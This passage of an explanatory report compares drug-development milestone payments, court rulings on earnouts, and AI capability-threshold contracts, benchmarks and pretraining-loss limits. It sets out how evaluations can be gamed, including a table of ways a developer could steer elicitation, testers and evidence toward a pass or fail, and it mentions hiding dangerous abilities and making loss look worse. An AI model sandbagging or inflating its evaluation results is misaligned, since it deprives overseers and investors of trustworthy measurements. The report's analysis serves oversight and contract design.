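If the company that decides whether to start Phase 2 receives a $15 million milestone payment for starting it, the payment adds to b in the same rule, and the manager will go ahead at a 17.5% chance of success. But under a licence, the large company usually makes the decision and owes the money. If it has no private benefit, the $15 million milestone raises the chance it requires from 37.5% to 45%, so it would drop a drug with a 40% chance that was worth continuing. The same contract can therefore lead to weak projects being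 continued or good ones being dropped, depending on whether the decision-maker receives the payment or owes it.

The timing of the payment matters because the small company that discovered the drug may know more about its weaknesses than the buyer does. At the rates in the table, a drug starting Phase 2 has about a 15% chance of approval, so a promise of $100 million on approval is worth about $15 million at that point. If the small company puts the chance at only 3%, that promise is worth $3 million to it, while a $15 million payment for starting Phase 2 would still be worth $15 million. Paying on approval therefore gives the company much less reason to push a drug it doubts. Royalties have a similar effect, since the company earns them only if the drug sells. The drawback is that a small company may run out of cash while it waits.

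### Small companies with one drug

Guedj and Scharfstein tested their rule on 235 cancer drugs that publicly listed companies took into trials between 1990 and 2002. They expected b to be large in a small company with only one or two drugs, whose managers might lose everything if they stopped development. Managers at an established company can move on to another drug. They counted a company as small if its revenue was $30 million or less, and split the small companies into two groups at $30 million in cash.

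| | Established companies | Small, with little cash | Small, with plenty of cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs in Phase 1 | 139 | 55 | 41 |
| Started Phase 2 within two years | 45.3% | 50.9% | 75.6% |
| Of those, started Phase 3 within three years | 34.9% | 25.0% | 3.2% |

Small companies also had worse results in Phase 2. Tumours shrank in about 6% of their patients, compared with 12% at established companies. Among drugs that moved quickly into Phase 2, the FDA eventually approved 8.5% of those from small companies and 28.6% of those from established ones.

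Guedj and Scharfstein found no sign, in the novelty of the drugs or the size of their markets, that small companies were instead making bolder bets with lower odds but bigger rewards. They also found that the small companies' successful drugs sold less, with average first-year sales of $12.7 million against $99.7 million for large companies' drugs. The sales gap is weak evidence, though, because it may reflect poor marketing. A Tilburg University thesis, *Essays on Organizational Choices and Innovation in the Biopharmaceutical Industry* (2026), finds that large companies are better at selling drugs, not at inventing them. That finding also makes it less likely that small companies simply had worse drugs to begin with.

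The study shows a broad pressure to continue development but doesn't isolate the effect of milestone payments. It also offers some evidence that the payments aren't the cause. About 62.5% of the small companies' drugs had a larger partner, which would typically help pay for the trials, and those drugs moved into Phase 2 at about the same rate as the others.

The result on cash and Laux's prediction that companies short of money will manipulate the most can both be right, although they seem to conflict. A company without cash has to persuade an investor, which gives it a reason to make its results look better than they are, but the investor can refuse. A company with cash can continue a hopeless project without asking anyone, and so can a developer that receives all its money at the start. The result on cash is based on small numbers, however (only one of 31 drugs from the cash-rich group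 reached Phase 3).

### Contracts and bonuses in large companies

Large companies develop some drugs under contract and own others outright, so researchers can compare how the same company treats the two. Guedj's 2005 thesis, *The effects of integration and organization on investment decisions and performance*, covers 4,057 drugs that 40 large companies developed between 1984 and 2001, including 447 that came from smaller companies under contract. The large companies continued the contract drugs more often than their own, although the contract drugs were less likely to succeed.

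If milestones only raised the large company's cost of continuing, it should have continued fewer of the contract drugs. Guedj suggests that rigid contracts made these drugs harder to drop. Licences often contain efforts clauses, and the small company can sue if it thinks its partner gave up too easily. His comparison therefore can't separate the effect of milestones from that of the rest of the contract. Rigidity can also be useful. Da Rin and colleagues cite a theory from the economist David Robinson in which companies put risky but valuable drugs under contract so that headquarters can't later move the money to something safer.

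Da Rin and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of paying for progress, though they study managers' bonuses rather than licence milestones. Their sample covers 3,802 drug projects at 42 of the largest companies between 2006 and 2020. Over the two decades to 2020, the share of these companies that tied part of their executives' variable pay to research goals, such as moving drugs to the next phase, rose from 14% to 69%. At companies that did this, about a quarter of variable pay depended on those goals.

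At companies with such bonuses, in-house drugs did worse in Phase 2 relative to licensed ones. Annual cash bonuses accounted for most of the effect. The gap showed no clear trend before companies introduced the bonuses and widened afterward, which counts against the idea that companies adopted them because their drugs were already failing. The number of in-house projects also grew, by about one after four years and two after nine, compared with a median of six per company.

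Da Rin and colleagues found no clear harm in Phase 1, Phase 3 or the FDA review. They argue that Phase 2 is different because the research team knows much more about the drug than its superiors do, and failure is so common that nobody gets blamed. Before Phase 3, senior managers have far more evidence and face a much larger bill, so they look more closely. AstraZeneca's review of its failures fits this account. Of 28 drugs that failed in Phase 2 for lack of effect, five had entered it on weak evidence, and the company suspected that yearly targets for the number of projects were partly responsible. "If you reward progression, you will get progression," said Hal Barron, GSK's head of research at the time.

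Licensed drugs did not get worse when companies introduced the bonuses. Da Rin and colleagues had expected this because companies examine a drug closely before licensing it and then owe a milestone payment when it advances. The payment may therefore offset the effect of the manager's bonus, although the study can't separate the payment's effect from that of the closer examination.

Unlike Guedj, the newer study found a higher success rate for licensed drugs, 13.6% of which got through all stages, compared with 5.3% of in-house drugs. The two studies cover different decades and count projects differently. Part of the newer gap comes from selection, because analysts already rated the licensed drugs as more likely to win approval when the companies signed the deals.

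### Suspicious clusters in trial results

Pressure to continue need not lead anyone to distort a result. Economists look for distortion by examining p-values. A p-value is the chance of seeing a result at least as strong as the one observed if the drug made no difference, and researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 5%. A trial with a p-value of 4.9% gives almost the same evidence as one with 5.1%, so honest reporting should produce about as many results just below 5% as just above it. A jump in the number just below 5% suggests that companies tried several analyses and chose the best, or left out unfavourable results.

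In *P-hacking in clinical trials and how incentives shape the distribution of results*, Adda, Decker and Ottaviani (2020) applied this test to Phase 2 and Phase 3 drug trials in the US public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov. Overall, they found no bunching of results just past the threshold, but they did find a jump at 5% in small companies' Phase 3 trials.

Adda and colleagues also found significant results more often in Phase 3 than in Phase 2. Some increase is expected, because companies tend to continue the drugs with good early results. Accounting for this explained almost all of the difference at large companies but only part of it at small ones. They had no data on contracts, so the unexplained part could come from milestone payments, the need to raise money, or the importance of one drug to a small company.

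Later work suggests that registering trials by the day the first patient enrolls may reduce this distortion. *Preregistration and Credibility of Clinical Trials* (Decker and Ottaviani, 2023) compared trials registered by that day with trials registered later, using 10,120 p-values from the main outcomes of 4,810 trials. The distribution of p-values had a clear jump at the 5% significance threshold in the late group and none in the early group. Less important outcomes showed no jump in either group, which makes sense if companies distort only the results that matter to them.

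Careful companies may both register early and report honestly, so Decker and Ottaviani also compared trials by the same sponsor, and the difference remained. This is good evidence that early registration helps, though not proof, because sponsors still chose which trials to register early. Manipulation that moves results well past 5% can also leave the distribution smooth, so the test would miss it. The test can also raise false alarms. Decker and Ottaviani left out Colgate-Palmolive because it had reported a p-value of exactly 5% for 137 of its 150 results, apparently by mistake.

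### What carries over to AI

The finding on Phase 2 bonuses probably applies best to AI. A company's decision to start Phase 2, like an AI developer's judgement about a capability threshold, is mostly internal, and the people closest to the work know things their superiors don't. The FDA's review, where Da Rin and colleagues found no effect, has no close equivalent for most AI models. Anyone reviewing a contract should therefore also ask for the bonus plans of the people who run the tests and approve the results, even if the contract itself pays only the company.

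The evidence on small companies also seems relevant to a developer with one important model, because its managers would lose a great deal by stopping. It suggests watching developers with plenty of cash as well as those about to run out.

Other features of drug development have weaker counterparts in AI, or none.

| | Drug development | AI capability threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The company chooses whether to continue, but the FDA decides on approval | Usually the developer, at every stage |
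| What is settled in advance | The sponsor publicly registers the main outcome around the start of the trial | The developer publishes the threshold but can revise it, and may judge the result on all the evidence |
| How hard the result is to change | Sponsors measure outcomes in patients, such as whether tumours shrink | Scores depend on how much effort the testers put into elicitation |
| Cost of trying again | A Phase 3 trial costs about $310 million | Another test may take only days |

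A false pass is easier to get when a test is inexpensive to repeat. If a model below the threshold has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck, ten independent attempts give it about a 40% chance of passing at least once. A drug company could hardly afford ten Phase 3 trials, and the trial registry would show them.

US rules allow sponsors to register a trial up to 21 days after it starts and to change the entry later, and they don't require a full plan for analysing the data. Yet trials registered by their first day showed no jump at 5%. An AI developer could copy this practice without waiting for a regulator, by recording its test and pass mark before it sees any results.

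The drug studies provide the least evidence about AI developers hiding dangerous abilities. They measure whether companies kept developing weak drugs or made them look more effective, which is like exaggerating a model's abilities to an investor. Hiding a dangerous ability is more like concealing a drug's side effect, and none of these studies measures how often companies did that.

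## What courts have decided about missed drug and device milestones

Lawsuits over unpaid milestones fill part of this gap, because the companies have to hand over their internal emails and forecasts. One buyer kept quiet about a patient's death while it was negotiating a milestone payment. Another ended a drug programme over safety doubts after two experts found no safety concern. Sellers tend to sue when the sums are large and their evidence looks strong, so the cases can't show how common such conduct is, but they show how judges read the contracts.

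The buyer's main obligation in these cases is to be diligent, as promised in the efforts clause. Several of the disputes went to the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears business cases without a jury.

### Johnson & Johnson and the Auris robots

In 2019 Johnson & Johnson (J&J) bought Auris Health, a maker of surgical robots, for $3.4 billion in cash plus up to $2.35 billion for meeting ten milestones. Eight depended on clearance by the FDA and two on sales. The largest clearance payment was $400 million, due if Auris's main robot, iPlatform, obtained a "510(k) premarket notification" for one upper and one lower abdominal procedure by the end of 2021. The 510(k) route is open to devices that are substantially equivalent to one already on the market, and has usually been the FDA's quickest.

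J&J never paid any of the $2.35 billion. Justice LeGrow (2026), in *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC*, set out the reasons for the Delaware Supreme Court. (Fortis represents Auris's former shareholders.)

J&J had promised to make the efforts it usually makes for "priority medical device products" of similar commercial potential. It could consider ten factors, beginning with "issues of efficacy and safety" and including competition, the difficulty of FDA approval and expected profit. It could not act with the intention of avoiding a milestone payment or let the cost of the payment influence its decisions.

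J&J was already developing a rival robot, Verb, which was behind schedule. Within days of closing the deal, it began comparing the two robots head-to-head. Surgeons performed seven difficult procedures with both over 25 days, and more than 80 Auris employees left their planned work to get an early prototype ready. iPlatform won, and J&J then decided to combine the two robots. It moved more than 200 Verb employees onto the iPlatform team, although its own forecast showed that this would cause a year's delay. When the chief executive asked why the combined robot was worth less than the two separate ones, the chief financial officer replied that the value improved "when you consider what will also happen with [the] contingent payment".

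J&J also chose a harder first operation than the milestone required, and replaced staff bonuses for the milestones with one bonus for a later clearance. By the end of 2021 it had shelved iPlatform without submitting it to the FDA. J&J both owed the milestone payments and controlled the work, and its own documents show that in making a technical decision it considered the money it would save by not paying them.

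J&J argued that the ten factors justified everything it had done, including the contest between the robots, which it described as a check on safety and efficacy. Both courts disagreed, holding that J&J could use the factors to choose among reasonable ways of reaching the milestones, but not to justify steps that would predictably undermine them. J&J had not put Velys, its own priority robot, through any similar test. So even if an efforts clause mentions safety, a buyer can't justify a decision merely by calling it a safety measure, and may still have to show that it treats the acquired product as it treats its own.

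The Court of Chancery awarded just over $1 billion in 2024, including interest. It multiplied each missed iPlatform payment by the chance of success that the two companies had estimated, on a blended basis, at the time of the merger:

- first milestone: $400 million × 75% = $300 million
- five later milestones: $750 million × 80% = $600 million

The court added about $61 million for fraud involving a different robot. A court can thus base damages on a forecast that a company wrote to price the deal.

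### When the official route changes

In August 2019, four months after the deal closed, the FDA told J&J that new surgical robots like iPlatform could no longer use the 510(k) route and would have to use De Novo, which is meant for novel devices and usually takes longer. J&J's staff expected a delay of about 60 days, well within the five months that Auris had allowed for surprises. But the contract provided for payment on 510(k) clearance and did not mention De Novo.

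The Court of Chancery filled the gap with the implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing, a duty that applies to every contract under Delaware law. It reasoned that both companies had wanted FDA clearance and that the change of route made little practical difference, so J&J should have pursued De Novo clearance and treated it as meeting the first milestone.

The Supreme Court reversed this part of the decision in January 2026. It held that a judge may add a term only when the contract is silent about something the parties could not have anticipated. All eight clearance milestones specified 510(k), and the De Novo route already existed when the parties signed. The FDA had warned Auris in October 2018 that 510(k) might be unavailable, and had publicly announced plans to modernise the programme. Fortis argued that everyone had considered 510(k) the only logical route. LeGrow answered that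 this showed the change was unlikely, not unforeseeable. Auris could have asked for a clause covering "any successor or alternative pathway" but did not.

The first milestone's $300 million was therefore lost, but the other $600 million survived. J&J still had to seek De Novo clearance as a step towards the later milestones, even though that clearance alone would have earned Auris nothing. Once iPlatform had De Novo clearance for a first use, it could have served as its own comparison device in later 510(k) applications. The parties then agreed on a final judgment of about $811 million, according to The Trebuchet's *Selendy Gay Secures Record-Breaking Earnout Award in Delaware Case*. The surviving awards total about $661 million, and the rest is presumably interest.

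An older Delaware case is even closer to the problem of a renamed capability threshold. A partnership agreement barred one partner from competing in "Cellular Service", which it defined by the federal licences of the time. Regulators later created a new class of licence for a similar service, and the other partners asked the court to extend the ban to it. The court refused because the parties had chosen their own term. The same problem could arise if a contract requires payment when a model reaches "High" under OpenAI's framework, and OpenAI later replaces that level with another. OpenAI has revised its framework before, so a judge would probably find the change foreseeable and leave the investor and developer with a milestone that nobody can reach.

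A developer controls its own framework, whereas J&J did not control the FDA. Delaware judges have let a company benefit from a change it made itself when the contract allowed it. The drug company Glaxo owed royalties until the last valid claim in certain patents expired, but the contract did not count claims that Glaxo had disclaimed, or given up. Glaxo disclaimed a key patent to stop the payments, and the Delaware Supreme Court allowed it. A developer whose contract refers to its framework "as amended" might escape an obligation by rewriting a threshold.

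The duty of good faith limits how a party can use its discretion. In a 1948 case, an underwriter could cancel a sale if "in [its] absolute judgment" market conditions made the sale inadvisable. The court still required the underwriter to judge honestly. A developer that alone decides whether a model has reached a milestone would probably owe its investor the same honesty. That duty would help the investor against a false report, but much less against an honest decision based on a weak test.

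*Earnout Lessons from Del. Supreme Court Decision in J&J v. Fortis Advisors* (2026) relays lawyers' advice to consider, when drafting drug and device deals, that a regulator might eliminate, replace or modify the approval a contract names, even if this seems remote. Similar changes to a safety framework are a realistic possibility.

### The patient death behind one milestone

The fraud award concerned Monarch, an Auris robot that guides instruments into the lungs. J&J would pay $100 million if the FDA cleared Monarch by the end of 2022 for destroying diseased tissue. Clearance depended on a J&J catheter that the FDA had not yet approved for use in the lungs. In a call on January 24, 2019, J&J's chief executive described the milestone as so certain that the company regarded the money as an "effective up front" payment.

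A patient in J&J's ten-person study of the catheter died on December 4, and the FDA opened an inspection nine days later. J&J's deal team learned of both on January 14, but Auris did not find out until after the sale.

J&J pointed out that it still put the milestone's chance at 85% in its internal analysis, and said that it had reported the death to the FDA, which published the report in a public database. The courts rejected both defences. Reckless indifference to the truth is enough for fraud in Delaware, and Auris had no reason to search a government website for a problem that J&J's chief executive had just implied did not exist. J&J also could not rely on a clause that limited claims after closing. Only J&J had promised that it was not relying on statements made outside the contract, so Auris could still sue over the call.

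An AI developer could make the same mistake by telling founders that their milestone was almost certain while its safety staff were investigating a result that might stop the work. Describing the result somewhere in a long system card might not protect the developer.

The courts held J&J liable for concealing the death but not for the delay that followed. After the sale, J&J spent time trying to persuade the FDA that it did not need another clinical trial for the catheter, failed, and missed the deadline. Fortis argued that J&J should have started the trial promptly. The Court of Chancery called J&J's approach flawed but found no breach, because J&J had been trying to reach the milestone and the contract let it consider FDA guidance and whether the product was under a clinical hold.

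### A $6.4 billion payment missed by 36 days

Bristol Myers Squibb bought the drug company Celgene in 2019 for $80.3 billion, according to Stempel (2025). For each share, Celgene's shareholders received one Bristol Myers share, $50 in cash and a contingent value right. The Second Circuit's *UMB Bank v. Bristol-Myers* (2026) explains that each right would pay $9 only if the FDA approved each of three Celgene drugs by its deadline. Even if each drug independently had a 90% chance of approval in time, the chance of payment would have been only 73%.

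Two of the deadlines fell on December 31, 2020. Bristol Myers met one but missed the other. The FDA didn't approve Breyanzi, a lymphoma treatment, until February 5, 2021, after delays in inspecting the plants that make it. By then the rights had expired, which saved Bristol Myers about $6.4 billion.

Holders of the rights accuse the company of causing the delay on purpose by being slow to send the FDA critical information and to get plants ready for inspection, as Claims Journal's *Bristol Myers Beats $6.4 Billion Lawsuit Over Delayed Cancer Drug* (2024) reports. The company had a financial motive. If Breyanzi would have earned $500 million a year in profit (an invented figure), a 36-day delay would have cost the company about $50 million, less than 1% of the payout it avoided. But an accidental delay would have saved it just as much, so the size of the saving doesn't prove intent.

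The holders and their trustee, UMB Bank, have brought several lawsuits:

| Lawsuit | Main claim | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trustee's first suit, 2021 | Bristol Myers failed to use the "Diligent Efforts" it had promised | A judge dismissed it in September 2024 over how UMB became trustee; an appeals court revived it in August 2026 |
| Trustee's second suit, 2024 | Breach of contract and of good faith | Some claims are going ahead |
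| Federal class action | Securities fraud | Dismissed, and an appeals court agreed in May 2025 |
| State suits in New York and New Jersey | The merger documents hid a plan to miss the Breyanzi deadline | Dismissed in 2024 |
| Suit by a former Celgene shareholder | Enforcement of the rights contract | Dismissed in May 2026 |

The securities claims failed partly because the holders had to allege facts that pointed strongly enough to an intent to deceive. Bloomberg Law's *Bristol-Myers Curbs Investor $6.4 Billion Payout Suit on Appeal* (2025) reports that the appeals court found their allegations inadequate. A claim under the efforts clause requires only that the company failed to be diligent, whatever the reason. In December 2025 Judge Jesse Furman let the trustee pursue that claim and another over the company's removal of the rights from the stock exchange, according to Bloomberg Law's *Bristol-Myers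 to Face $6.7 Billion Celgene Deal Payout Suit* (2025). He refused to reconsider in May 2026, according to the list of court papers in UMB Bank's *Holders of Contingent Value Rights*.

The former shareholder lost because he had no right to enforce the contract himself, according to Bloomberg Law's *Bristol-Myers Shuts Down Lawsuit Over Celgene Investor Rights* (2026). Scattered holders have to act through a trustee, and the trustee needed almost two years to recover from a dispute about its own appointment. More than five years after the first suit, no court has decided whether Bristol Myers deliberately delayed Breyanzi, or whether it was diligent enough.

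This is the clearest case of a safety regulator's timetable determining whether a payment was due. The contract made the whole sum depend on an event happening by a fixed date, and that event depended on the FDA's inspectors as well as on Bristol Myers. OpenAI's 25 days of uncertainty over Astra suggest that an AI safety review could cause a delay of similar length.

### When a buyer may stop a programme

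The J&J contract had an inward-facing efforts clause, which measures the buyer's efforts against those it makes for its own similar products. An outward-facing clause measures them against the efforts of similarly placed companies. Buyers usually prefer inward-facing clauses because they know their own habits, but LeGrow notes that they can favour the seller when the buyer is an industry leader and the comparison is with its priority products.

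In 2018, Alexion Pharmaceuticals accepted an outward-facing clause when it bought Syntimmune, which was developing an antibody for rare autoimmune diseases. Alexion paid $400 million upfront and promised $800 million more for eight milestones. For seven years, it had to use commercially reasonable efforts to reach them. The first milestone, worth $130 million, was a successful Phase 1 trial, which the contract defined by five criteria.

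In *Shareholder Representative Services LLC v. Alexion Pharmaceuticals, Inc.* (Zurn, 2024), the drug program first had bad luck when much of the drug supply was contaminated and the pandemic halted trials. Then in July 2021 AstraZeneca bought Alexion and promised investors $500 million in recurring savings, which Alexion had to deliver. Within three weeks, Alexion paused a trial that was about to treat its first patient.

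Safety doubts arose in the following months, and Alexion began to describe trial data as new and unexpected, although earlier data had shown similar features. A safety committee allowed an interrupted trial to resume. Less than a week later, a primate died in a toxicology study, which suggested the drug might be unsafe in humans, and Alexion paused the trial again. An immunology expert at AstraZeneca and an outside expert found no safety concern in the trial data, and further checks found that the death did not indicate a danger to people. Alexion nevertheless ended the programme in December, citing mainly the trial data. By then it had cut its estimated chance of success in two diseases from 30% and 34% to 10%, according to Goodwin (2025).

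Vice Chancellor Zurn found a breach of the efforts clause in the decision to end the programme, rather than in the pauses before it. Under the ruling, a buyer can still act on an alarming result, but once its experts have cleared the product, it needs another good reason to make the stop permanent.

She also ruled that the trial had met the first milestone, which Alexion had denied. The parties disputed two of the five criteria, and she interpreted those herself. The payment had been due in October 2022, almost two years before her ruling. If a contract and a safety framework used the same test, a judge could likewise decide that a model had crossed a dangerous threshold long after the developer had treated it as safe. That ruling would settle the investor's claim but come too late to protect anyone from the model.

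The court awarded the $130 million at once, and in June 2025 it awarded damages of more than $180 million for the breach of the efforts clause. In August 2026 the judge was still settling the final figure. She had to deduct about $12 million that Syntimmune's former shareholders owed Alexion because Syntimmune had broken a promise about how it made the drug supply. She also had to decide when interest on the rest should run (Zurn, 2026, *Shareholder Representative Services, LLC v. Alexion Pharmaceuticals, Inc*).

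Buyers have also won. In *Himawan v. Cephalon*, which Nossaman's *Delaware Courts Sharpen Focus on Earn Outs* (2026) discusses alongside the later J&J ruling, the buyer had stopped developing an antibody for an inflammatory disease of the oesophagus after disappointing trials. The contract held the buyer to the standard of companies with similar resources and expertise, and the Court of Chancery found in 2024 that such a company could also have stopped. A clause that compares the buyer with other companies can therefore let it abandon a project, but the buyer needs evidence that others would have made the same choice.

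Some contracts give sellers less protection and forbid only actions whose main purpose is to avoid the payment. In a case against the device maker Medtronic, Fortis could not prove such a purpose. According to Hughes Hubbard's *Earnouts*, the court observed that Medtronic had treated the acquired products no differently from its other assets. Sellers can also bargain for control of their old business, and the Court of Chancery enforced such terms in *Fortis Advisors v. Krafton* (2026). If the founders of an AI company obtain such control, their contract should state whether the buyer's safety staff can still order a pause.

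### An AI model paused under a safety framework

These rulings allow a rough forecast for AI. Suppose a developer buys a small AI company for $300 million and promises its founders another $100 million if their model passes a software-security test within 24 months. In month 21, the model is on course to pass in month 23. The developer's safety staff then report that they can't rule out that the model has reached the highest cybersecurity threshold in the developer's safety framework. The framework requires a pause, which lasts three months, and the model passes in month 26. The founders don't receive the additional $100 million, and they sue.

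In the first scenario, the developer promised to give the model the same efforts as its own priority models, and it may take cost, technical difficulty and safety into account. It will probably win. Its position resembles J&J's after the patient's death, when a concern the contract allowed slowed the work without replacing the goal. Its best evidence would be a record of pausing its own models, like the one OpenAI created with Astra.

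Without the word "safety" in the list, the result would be much less certain. The founders could argue that the developer had already published its framework when it signed, so it could foresee a pause and should have negotiated the right to make one. The Supreme Court refused to give Auris a protection it had failed to negotiate, and the founders would want the same rule applied to the developer. The developer could fairly reply that it treats its own priority models the same way, so the pause meets the standard in the contract. If it is a large developer, it could also reply that California's SB 53 requires it to follow its published framework. Either reply might succeed.

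Omitting safety from the clause is even riskier if the clause is outward-facing, meaning that a judge compares the developer with other companies. The founders could point to a rival with no comparable threshold, and the developer could lose because it was more careful than the companies it was compared with. Anthropic's February 2026 policy, for example, had no threshold for cyberattacks.

The developer's conduct matters as well as the wording:

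| What the developer does | Safety is a permitted reason | The list omits safety |
|---|---|---|
| Pauses the model as it would its own, and resumes when the safeguards are ready | The developer probably wins | Uncertain |
| Pauses the founders' model but keeps working on a similar one of its own | The founders probably win | The founders probably win |
| Abandons the model after its safety staff have cleared it, with no other good reason | The founders probably win | The founders probably win |
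| Counts the $100 million saving as a reason for the pause | The founders probably win if the contract forbids this | The founders probably win |

The wording also determines who pays for a genuine pause. Contract damages aim to put the founders where they would have been if the developer had kept its promise. Because the model did pass in month 26, a judge who sides with the founders might award them nearly the whole $100 million. The developer would then pay about as much as it would have without the pause, plus interest and legal fees.

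If the developer wins because the clause names safety, the pause saves it $100 million at the founders' expense. Naming safety protects a developer that pauses for real safety reasons, but combined with a fixed deadline, it also gives the developer a reason to prolong a pause and gives founders who still run the tests a reason to withhold a worrying result. Extending the deadline by the length of the pause would largely remove both incentives. The founders would have until month 27, their model would pass in month 26, and the developer would owe them the $100 million.

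## Choosing the measure and who applies it

J&J avoided $300 million in damages because its contract named only one route to FDA clearance. A contract that ties payment to an AI capability depends on many more such details. The parties must agree on what the test measures, who runs it and when, which setup the model uses, how much elicitation the testers do, and who may see the evidence. Any of these choices can change the result even if the model stays the same.

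The table shows which test result a developer would prefer if it cared only about money. It may want a pass, to collect a payment, or a fail, to avoid costly safeguards.

| Choice | To collect a payment | To avoid costly safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| What the test measures | Tasks the model already does well | Tasks it still fails |
| Test setup | Tools built around this model | A plain setup that suits no model in particular |
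| Elicitation | Many attempts and careful preparation | One attempt and little preparation |
| Date | Before the contract's deadline | As late as possible, with no retest |
| Tester | Someone who gives the model the benefit of the doubt | Someone who demands overwhelming proof of danger |
| Evidence | Show the successes | Show the failures |

An investor who regrets the deal also wants a failing score. Investors are therefore a good check on inflated scores, but no party to the contract is sure to object when a score is too low.

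### What the test measures

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, gives them tasks that people have also done and rates each task's difficulty by how long people took. In November 2026 it added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models kept improving quickly at work such as coding, where a computer can check the answer, but were weaker where success takes judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

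This gap would matter to the hypothetical investor who pays $600 million for "an automated researcher". If a program can check the answers to most of the ten research questions, the system may pass a year earlier than it would on questions that need judgement. Either kind of list would be a fair reading of the phrase. The developer would prefer the checkable questions for the investor's contract and the judgement questions for its safety framework.

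A test can also become too easy to be useful. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Once models get nearly everything right, a test no longer separates a strong model from a much stronger one. If a contract runs for three years, a test that looked hard at signing may be of little use for detecting a dangerous level of ability by the end.

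One answer is to combine many tests, as the research group Epoch AI does in its Capabilities Index, which merges benchmark results into one score. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which Google DeepMind funded. To limit cherry-picking, Epoch AI runs its own tests and collects results from independent leaderboards, which publish scores whether good or bad. It acknowledges that developers can still train for particular benchmarks, so the index may overrate some models.

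Anyone who writes an index into a contract also has to specify the version. Epoch AI gives OpenAI's o3 model a score of 147.06, with a 90% range from 145.34 to 148.51, while Anthropic's internal version of the index gives it 149. A payment due at a score of 148 would depend on which version the contract used, although the two scores differ by little more than the margin of error. On November 4, 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* announced a new statistical method for the index, so Epoch AI's own scores can also change during a contract.

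Such a scale has no natural unit, which is a problem for any trigger based on the speed of progress. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that modelling assumptions determine the size of each step on the index. Suppose three models, released a year apart, score 100, 110 and 130. The rate of progress has doubled, from 10 points a year to 20. Another index could rank the same models in the same order but score them 100, 115 and 130, a steady 15 points a year.

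### Pretraining loss as a common limit

In late 2026 the chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic argued in public about pretraining loss, a measure that needs no benchmarks. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing and code. The model's loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. Testers calculate it by averaging the negative logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next.

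If a model gives two words chances of 50% and 25%, its loss on them is (0.69 + 1.39) / 2 = 1.04. A better model that gives the same words chances of 60% and 40% has a lower loss, about 0.71. Perplexity is the same quantity on a different scale, and "log-perplexity" is another name for loss.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed on November 22 that developers agree on shared safety limits, based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross each limit until they are good enough at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Pachocki also published OpenAI's own figures. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. He expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70.

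An investor might like loss too, because a computer can calculate it from a fixed set of text without a panel's judgment. Predicting when a model will reach a given loss is harder. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the old pace and less than five months at the new one. A contract milestone that seemed years away in 2025 could therefore have come due within months.

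The measurements use text from OpenAI's own codebase, so outsiders can't easily repeat them. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the sudden bend in the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI says the amount of test text is small.

Anthropic replied on December 4. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. The main one is that loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. The table gives his figures for four OpenAI models, as reported by Faisal (2026) in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. The scores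 come from Anthropic's version of the Capabilities Index.

| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

In Kaplan's words, loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". If developers had agreed not to go below a loss of 0.89, the limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Similarly, three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet scored 130, 133 and 140 at nearly identical losses.

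If an investor had agreed to pay once a model scored 145, while the safety framework required extra precautions at a loss of 0.89, o3 would have earned its developer the payment without triggering the precautions. If the payment had been tied to the loss instead, GPT-4.5 would have triggered it rather than o3, despite being the weaker model.

Kaplan expects that a loss limit would also lead some developers to pretrain smaller models and rely on heavier reinforcement learning, which may be less safe. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic also worries that developers would use the waiting time to find better training methods.

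Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* examines reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with the same loss, capability scores still rose 52% as fast as scores at the open-weight frontier, with a 95% range from 35% to 75%. If that holds for the leading companies, a limit would at best halve the pace of improvement. Ivanov is unsure that it does, especially once a limit leaves developers with no way to improve their models except at the same loss.

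The measured loss is also easy to change. It depends on the test text and on how a developer splits text into pieces, so Kaplan compares only the shapes of the two companies' curves, not their heights. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) argue in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a company could make its loss look worse without making its model less capable, and that some changes would be hard to classify as cheating or honest engineering. Auditors would have to read the training code and data, and try to draw out abilities that the company had hidden. In the post, Pachocki doesn't say who would do this.

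Larsen and colleagues would still support the limit. They think outsiders would notice the worst abuses, that a third party could build a shared test set fairly easily, and that a concrete number is harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case. They worry more that unused training methods would pile up during the pause and cause a sudden jump in capabilities when it ended.

Kaplan prefers combining three measures: a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also wants outside auditors inside the companies. His argument is stronger for a contract that shares a threshold with a safety framework, because both the investor and the safety team care about the finished model. Loss works better as an early warning, since the developer can measure it months before there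 is a finished model to test.

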